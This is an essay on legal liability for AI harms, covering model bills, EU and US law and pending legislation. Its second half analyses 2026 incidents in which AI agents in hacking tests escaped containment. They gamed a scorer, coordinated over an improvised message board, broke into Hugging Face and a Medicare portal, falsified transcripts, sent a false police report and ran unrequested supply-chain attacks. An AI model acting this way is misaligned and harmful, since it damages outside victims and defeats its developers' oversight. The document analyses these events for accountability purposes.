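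Frontier developers could form a similar pool. If eight of them each promised up to $20 billion, victims of one company's disaster could draw on $160 billion. Developers would have a reason to inspect one another, though they might object to revealing their secrets to competitors. If the disaster caused $1 trillion in damage, the remaining $840 billion would fall on the victims or on taxpayers. Even modest compulsory insurance would still be useful, because an outside insurer would lose money if it misjudged the developer's safety.

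### What strict liability adds

The best argument for strict liability is that it encourages developers to take precautions that courts can't see. To prove negligence, a claimant must identify something the developer should have done, and the evidence may be in an abandoned experiment or an internal message. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no outsider would think of.

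Strict liability also affects whether developers release a model at all. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but its model is still expected to cause $50 million in harm and earn $30 million in profit each year. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million a year, so it would keep the model off the market or wait for a safer one.

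Strict liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm and victims can trace it to the developer's model. It therefore suits medium-sized accidents better than the largest disasters, unless a legislature combines it with insurance or punitive damages.

### The Future of Life Institute's two bills

The Future of Life Institute published model bills in July 2026 for both product liability and strict liability. The product liability bill, by Tsalidis, declares that a frontier model is a product, even when the developer sells it as an online service. It attributes harmful outputs to the model whether or not anybody foresaw them. A company couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

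The developer counts as the manufacturer unless somebody else has substantially altered the model. Developers, distributors and deployers whose acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full award from any one of them. Suppose a court awards the woman in hospital $2 million and finds the second company 70 per cent responsible and the developer 30 per cent. If the second company goes bankrupt, she can collect the full $2 million from the developer. The developer may then try to recover $1.4 million from the second company, but it bears the risk that its customer can't pay.

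The bill also voids any contract in which another company promises to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a large AI provider that has used a contract to shift responsibility. Its updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

She would still have to prove a defect. The bill lists factors for the court to consider:

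- whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm;
- whether the companies had reasonable protocols for security, misuse, monitoring and incidents;
- whether the developer's tests before release were rigorous and independent enough for the model's abilities.

A stop button that nobody could use in time wouldn't protect the developer from liability. This could be a serious problem for developers of autonomous agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that agents often act too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

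Developers would have to keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behaviour for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. This rule would help the woman a lot, because she otherwise has no way to learn what the tests found. Under the bill, even a careful developer could lose, because neither obeying every regulation nor matching the state of the art guarantees a defence.

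The strict liability bill requires no proof of defect but covers much less. It applies only to catastrophic harm, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be liable, and deployers, universities and end users would be exempt. Victims could sue individually or as a class, attorneys general could seek civil penalties, and companies couldn't force victims into private arbitration.

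For five years after release, developers of open-weight models would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use of the model or its derivatives. This would give them a strong reason to test the model without its safeguards, but it would also make them responsible for copies they can't control.

The harm can come from one event or build up over any 12 months, and adding up separate events could produce odd results. A model that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health might contribute to 100 deaths in a year through rare errors while preventing many more. The institute's thresholds don't subtract the lives the model saved. A less popular model with a worse error rate might never reach the threshold.

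The bill's larger weakness is the judgment-proof problem. The bill covers the disasters most likely to exceed a developer's assets, but the institute's summary of its provisions includes no compulsory insurance. In the $1 trillion example, the company would still decline the $2 billion programme. The bill would do more to prevent a $5 billion disaster, because a large developer could pay the damages.

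### Ball's protection for certified developers

Dean Ball's opt-in scheme would instead protect certified developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and be audited every year.

Ball makes a version of the argument about hammers, pointing out that victims of telephone fraud can't normally sue the phone company. But he thinks it would be unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and the taxpayer if agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Under his scheme, developers would bear part of the cost by meeting a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires.

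He prefers private bodies because he expects them to adopt new technology and find money more easily than a government agency. A single regulator would also give professions that AI threatens one obvious place to lobby for rules against it.

The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a model that escaped its developer's control. The woman in hospital could probably still sue the developer, because the agent guessed the password without being told to. If the wholesaler had ordered the break-in out of spite, she could sue only him and perhaps the second company, and he might have no money. Ball suggests that a legislature could remove the protection for very large harms, such as damage above $500 million.

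Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation. A legislature could strengthen this safeguard by making certifiers post a large bond, which they would forfeit if they certified carelessly.

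Under the institute's product bill, a court can find a model defective even if the developer followed every standard. Ball's scheme instead protects developers who follow the standard from liability for misuse. This gives companies certainty but depends heavily on the certifier to find the right precautions. The institute's bill keeps developers under pressure to look for better precautions, but it makes verdicts less predictable.

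A tougher liability law could work together with Ball's bargain, in which developers accept demanding audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Few developers would accept such audits if they would probably win the lawsuits anyway. A tougher law would make the bargain more attractive.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU has moved further than the United States on ordinary injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on the customer's computer or the company's servers. It excludes free, open-source software that the developer doesn't supply commercially.

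A victim has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the wholesaler's agent had injured a woman in Lyon, she could sue the second company as the agent's manufacturer and, if the model itself was defective, the developer as a component manufacturer. Either could be liable to her for the full amount, and neither could avoid that liability by contract. If the developer were outside the EU, she might also have a claim against the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative.

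The directive makes it easier for the claimant to prove her case. Once she has a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose what they know, and it must presume a defect if they refuse. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict it. This defence could help the developer of a model with a dangerous tendency that no known test had revealed. The developer would have to show that nobody could have found the tendency, which is harder than showing that its own staff hadn't.

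Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the pharmacies would need another route to recover their losses. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and personal data, but not purely financial loss. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by presuming a causal link in some cases, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

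### What American courts have decided

American courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. They have traditionally separated an object from the ideas it conveys. In a 1991 case, two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in the book. A developer could argue that it doesn't cover a model's answers either, because they are like the encyclopedia's text.

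In the most important ruling so far, in 2025, a federal court in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character Technologies and Google go ahead. She alleged that Character Technologies' chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. According to Moody's, her claims concerned product features, such as the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, rather than the ideas in the chatbot's messages. The court ruled only that the case could continue and did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

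This reasoning should help people harmed by AI agents. An agent that restarts a server has done more than express an idea, and the woman could point to design features such as the agent's unrestricted access. The reasoning helps less when the harm comes from a model's bad advice or its instructions for a weapon.

Hacking law has a different gap because it may not cover a developer that didn't know what its agent was doing. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires the access to be intentional. Dickinson Wright notes that under the leading restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. That prevents a company from blaming the software, but it supports holding the user liable at least as much as the developer. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human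 did them and "no one could be liable under current law", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

The Trump administration is nevertheless relying on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that it works better than new rules.

### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed to fill the gaps:

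| Proposal | Whom a claimant or prosecutor could pursue | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers and deployers | Product liability, including careless design and inadequate warnings |
| Trump America AI Act, draft of March 2026 | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or misuse a product | Negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Recklessness for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers |
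| CLAIM Act, draft of October 2026 | Developers | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act to classify AI systems as products. Hawley's office compares a harmful chatbot to a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would let courts infer a defect from some incidents and would treat violations of safety laws as defects. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act covers financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) that claimants wouldn't have to show that a better design existed if the one used were "manifestly unreasonable".

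The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, addresses the problem of intent. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Frontier developers test for hacking ability and publish the results, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A company that avoided testing couldn't use its ignorance as a defense if it had reason to know the agent could hack.

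The bill includes criminal liability, and Murphy says company heads could face prison. This partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison whether or not the company can pay. State and federal attorneys general could also ask a court to block an agent before it does more damage.

Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring describe both this bill and the Hawley-Murphy bill as creating claims over hacking incidents. Trahan's bill would help the woman in hospital more, if it covers her kind of injury, because she wouldn't have to examine the developer's safeguards. The Hawley-Murphy bill may be easier to pass because it gives a careful developer a defence.

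None of these proposals has become law. Hawley's position is also unusual among Republicans, most of whom have preferred voluntary commitments.

### Whether lawsuits can do the job

Critics of liability point out that victims often can't prove what caused their injury. Disclosure rules can help when the evidence is in a company's logs, but sometimes no log could show whether the model made a difference. If a model raises the chance that a terrorist's attack succeeds from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, then 10 of every 15 successful attacks would have succeeded anyway. In any single case, the model more likely than not made no difference, so under the ordinary standard of proof every victim loses and the developer pays nothing, even though its model caused a third of the successful attacks.

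Strict liability doesn't fix this, because the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm. A legislature could make the developer pay a third of the damages in every case, which would give the developer the right incentive on average. In a partial precedent from 1980, California's highest court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't identify which company's pills had harmed them. But a court can look up market shares, while the figures of 10 and 15 per cent would have to come from disputed experiments.

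Another objection is that lawsuits come too late. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) argues that courts are "fundamentally reactive" and that children need protection before harm occurs. Defenders of liability reply that companies act on the lawsuits they expect as well as the ones they have lost. For this reason, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. It argues that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

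The reply works well for harms that are common and that a company can afford to pay for. It is much weaker for a disaster that comes without warning, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil also accepts that liability can't sensibly cover some indirect harms. If one company's release pushes its rivals to move faster and take less care, a court couldn't fairly hold the first company liable for a rival's accident. Those risks need rules that apply before release.

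Developers and their allies worry most that liability will deter useful work. A developer may have to pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion, gives users and the public another $5 billion in benefits, and does $2 billion in expected harm. Society gains $4 billion, but a developer under strict liability would expect to lose $1 billion and would withdraw the model.

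The developer could raise its price, since many users would pay more. That works poorly if most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, as it does when a model helps find a new drug, and it doesn't work at all for weights the developer gives away. A negligence rule avoids the problem by exempting careful developers from liability, but then the victims bear the $2 billion. Nonnecke also points to the car and toy industries, which remained large and profitable despite decades of safety rules. Both industries can charge their customers for safety, so the comparison fits commercial models better than open ones.

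Vaccines are a closer match, because they protect people who never buy them. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, Congress created a compensation fund in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for compensation to people with certain injuries, who don't have to prove fault, and manufacturers get substantial protection from lawsuits. A similar fund for AI could compensate the woman in hospital quickly and keep useful models on sale. But taxing every developer at the same rate would give none of them a reason to be safer than the others, so the rate would have to depend on how dangerous each developer's models are.

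## Assigning responsibility in the incidents of 2026

Unlike the invented case, in which one agent guessed one password, the real incidents of 2026 involved hundreds of agents, software from several companies and, in some cases, testers who worked for neither the developer nor the victim. Two ideas from the ethics of technology help explain why it was so hard to say who was responsible.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

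The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. In governments, so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody can identify who made it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, since teams write software together and build it on other people's components. Each contributor can say, often truthfully, that their part was small and that they didn't know what the others were doing.

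In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns follows rules its maker didn't write and may be unable to foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that it can't fairly blame anyone for some of the harm they do.

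If many people share responsibility, a court can divide the damages among them. If Matthias is right, a legislature can still make somebody pay, as strict liability does, but it can't claim that they did anything wrong.

The main reply to Matthias is that people chose to build the machine and run it. Someone who lights a bonfire on a dry, windy day can't predict which house will burn but is still responsible for lighting it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, makes the same argument. It calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and decided to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

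This reply shows that somebody is responsible for taking the risk. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and could have done, which differs between the incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI trained the models that broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI also ran the test they were taking, with reduced safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

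METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended fault in the benchmark, so they looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some joined even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

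According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five data sets that seemed connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

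Other people's mistakes helped the agents. Hugging Face's software had flaws, and some of its users' credentials were in a public data set. Another company had developed the system that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages, and that system also had flaws. The agents also used a service on the cloud platform Modal. A customer had left it open to anyone on the internet, according to a statement by Modal's technology chief (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each of these people and companies could have blocked one route, but only OpenAI knew that it was running thousands of agents trained to find such routes.

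Knowledge was also scattered within OpenAI, as OpenAI's technical report shows:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package system. They took it offline and began repairs.
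- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. The next day, agents were on the internet again.

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it twice. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, and a good reason to place legal duties on the company as a whole, which can decide who has to tell whom.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it connected the alarm to the attack and informed Hugging Face the next day. According to California's complaint, however, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

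OpenAI has since published its findings, tightened its safeguards and called the incident a "warning shot". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an agent in another OpenAI test got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public data. OpenAI had again trained the model and run the test, but this time the victim did not notice the intrusion.

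OpenAI found out about the intrusion in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The government may have been responsible for some of the later delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

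Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the agent had reached no personal health records. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had wanted to establish more facts first, and had treated the breach as a matter for their technical counterparts. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon says OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

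Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. This is sensible advice because criminals will use similar agents and nobody can reliably stop them. California objects in its complaint that businesses and public bodies shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. California has the better argument about tests, since OpenAI can stop its own.

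### When someone else runs the test

Meta and Anthropic have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Meta blamed Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Google has reported similar unauthorised access during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

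An evaluator that builds the test environment is at fault if it carelessly leaves a route to the internet open. The developer knows more about the model, and would be at fault if it had seen the model escape before and didn't warn the evaluator. A contract between them can settle which one ultimately bears the cost, but it can't stop a company that the model hacked from suing either of them, because that company never signed it.

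Under American tort law, a business that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. Exceptions apply when the business chose an incompetent contractor or the work is inherently dangerous. Testing a hacking model without its safeguards looks like inherently dangerous work, though no court seems to have decided this. If that exception applied, a developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that the evaluator made the mistake.

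Holding the developer liable for accidents during outside testing would be sensible, because it could otherwise give its riskiest tests to a small firm that couldn't pay for the damage. The evaluator should remain liable too, or it would have less reason to be careful. The state laws encourage outside testing but don't assign responsibility for accidents during such tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, tested Astra before its release. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, were switched off for the test. According to The Next Web, Astra carried out software supply-chain attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that others install.

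The test harmed nobody because it was entirely simulated. The testers couldn't predict which runs would go wrong, but they could make sure that none of the targets was real. This supports the reply to Matthias, because a human decision about containment meant that what could have been an attack was instead a useful measurement.

Switching off the filters was reasonable because officials needed to know what the model could do if someone got past them. But with the filters off, containment is the main protection. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

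If a model escaped from a British government test and damaged an American company, the company could try to sue the government in England. A suit in the United States would probably fail, because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits there. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the case of a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of hacking his computer, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. The company would therefore have a strong reason to sue the developer, even though officials had run the test.

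### Why hacking laws fit badly

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so, which would break California's computer-crime law.

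It would be difficult to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Nobody has shown that an employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew about the attack while it was happening. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the access was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that, a court could usually treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But a model isn't an employee, and if the law treats it as a tool, it has no knowledge for a court to attribute to OpenAI.

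LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". This closes part of Matthias's gap in civil cases, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of its case, including knowledge. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

LASST could argue that OpenAI knew enough, because its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. American courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, when someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. But OpenAI investigated and made repairs before it resumed the tests, which counts against wilful blindness. Even if its staff knew that agents might escape, they may not have known that the agents would enter another company's computers.

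Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data also requires intent and knowledge. Australia's Criminal Code lets a court attribute fault to a company whose culture tolerated or encouraged an offence, so a prosecutor might not need to prove that an executive knew about it. But an employee, agent or officer of the company must have committed the act, and "agent" in this legal sense probably does not include software. The government is still considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law.

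The problem also arises outside hacking. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide report, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Laws against false reports typically apply only to someone who knew the report was false.

### What negligence would ask

A negligence claim wouldn't require anyone to have known about the attack. A court would ask what a careful developer would have done with the information OpenAI had, especially on 27 June, when staff let the run continue, and on 7 July, when the company resumed testing.

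A claimant could use OpenAI's technical report, which concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. A monitor that alerts staff, unlike filters that block hacking, would not have spoiled the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

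A claimant would probably have the better argument that OpenAI was careless, because it resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of one of its own systems. In its defence, OpenAI could say that it had repaired the flaws it knew about and that the agents then found another. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but courts aren't supposed to judge carelessness by hindsight.

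Compensation would be harder to get, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 California's highest court refused such damages to businesses that had lost trade because of a large gas leak nearby. If a court treated Hugging Face's investigation and repairs as purely financial losses, the company could prove carelessness and still recover little.

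### Which incidents a reporting law would have caught

Because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, doesn't require an injury, it would have caught more of these incidents than the state laws.

| Incident | Reportable under the state laws? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| Intrusions in tests of Meta's and Google's models | Not unless they injured someone | Probably, if an outsider's test counts |
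| Medicare | No | Yes, once OpenAI had found it |
| British simulation | No | Probably not, since the model never left the simulation |

The doubt about Hugging Face comes from California's clause on models that deceive their developers, which exempts tests designed to elicit deception. METR found that agents successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, though only on a small scale. The exemption might not apply to ExploitGym, because it tests hacking rather than deception. Even then, the state would have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

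Under the FRONTIER Act, the Medicare report would have gone to the US government, and Australia would have relied on American officials to pass it on. A duty to tell the government therefore doesn't replace a duty to tell the victim. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this.

A law that sets a deadline for reporting incidents also needs to require monitoring, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Information Age reports that OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of old data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that by early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents that affected them. Without that search, many of them might never have known.

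### Harm during testing

All four events happened during training or testing, and many rules take effect only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI would never have had to publish a transparency report for a research model it didn't plan to release. California's law does require summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it is debatable whether testing a model counts as using it.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly. The Act might therefore apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack but not to the part played by the research model, which caused most of the damage.

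Product liability has a similar gap. The EU's directive gives a manufacturer a defence if it never put the product on the market, and American product liability generally applies to sellers and distributors. Negligence and computer-crime law don't depend on a release, so they are the main remedies for harm caused during testing, despite their weaknesses.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR, an evaluator that investigates incidents. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic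 executives. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said reviews of the logs showed that the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI told the agents to solve a task but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. If regulators adopt Ferguson's view, developers will find it harder to use a model's autonomy as an excuse.

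Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have signalled that when they take control of Congress in January, their oversight will include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

California's lawsuit is the most detailed case so far. The state says OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control and had publicly reported only 27 of them before the lawsuit. It also alleges that when an agent escaped from a training run on 20 September, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. If the state proves this, it could be more damaging than the July evidence, because OpenAI had already announced stronger safeguards. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

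Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general said her office had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", Thomas reports in *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*. Earlier in the year, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. In an autumn filing that cites the hacks, he asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

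LASST's suit is unusual because Hugging Face isn't part of it. LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. California's highest court recognized a similar harm in a 2023 unfair competition case. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". None of these cases appears to have produced a judgment or a settlement over the hacking.

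### Evidence in the developer's hands

All these claimants and investigators depend on logs that the developers hold. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation and could redact non-public information from the published report. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

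California had subpoena power but says it received only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A private victim would need a lawsuit under way before it could demand even that much.

METR now wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards an incident involved and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. A possible precedent is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand records after a plane crash. The law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits, so companies have less reason to fear its findings. A similar board for AI would give the public a reliable account, but victims would still have to prove their cases separately.

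### Hundreds of agents acting together

One agent shared the Hugging Face credentials, others found ways in, and another coordinated much of the wider effort to trick the scorer. This division of work makes little difference to who is responsible, because all of the agents belonged to OpenAI.

The penalty could depend heavily on how violations are counted. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The maximum total would be $5,000 if the break-in counts as one violation, $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents counts as one, and about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed counts as one.

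Responsibility would be much harder to divide if agents from different companies worked together. Suppose 600 agents from one company and 100 from another met on a public website and broke into a hospital together. Dividing the damages in proportion to the number of agents would charge the first company six times as much, even if one of the second company's agents had found the only way in. Under joint and several liability, the hospital could collect the full amount from either company, but it would first have to find out whose agents had attacked it.
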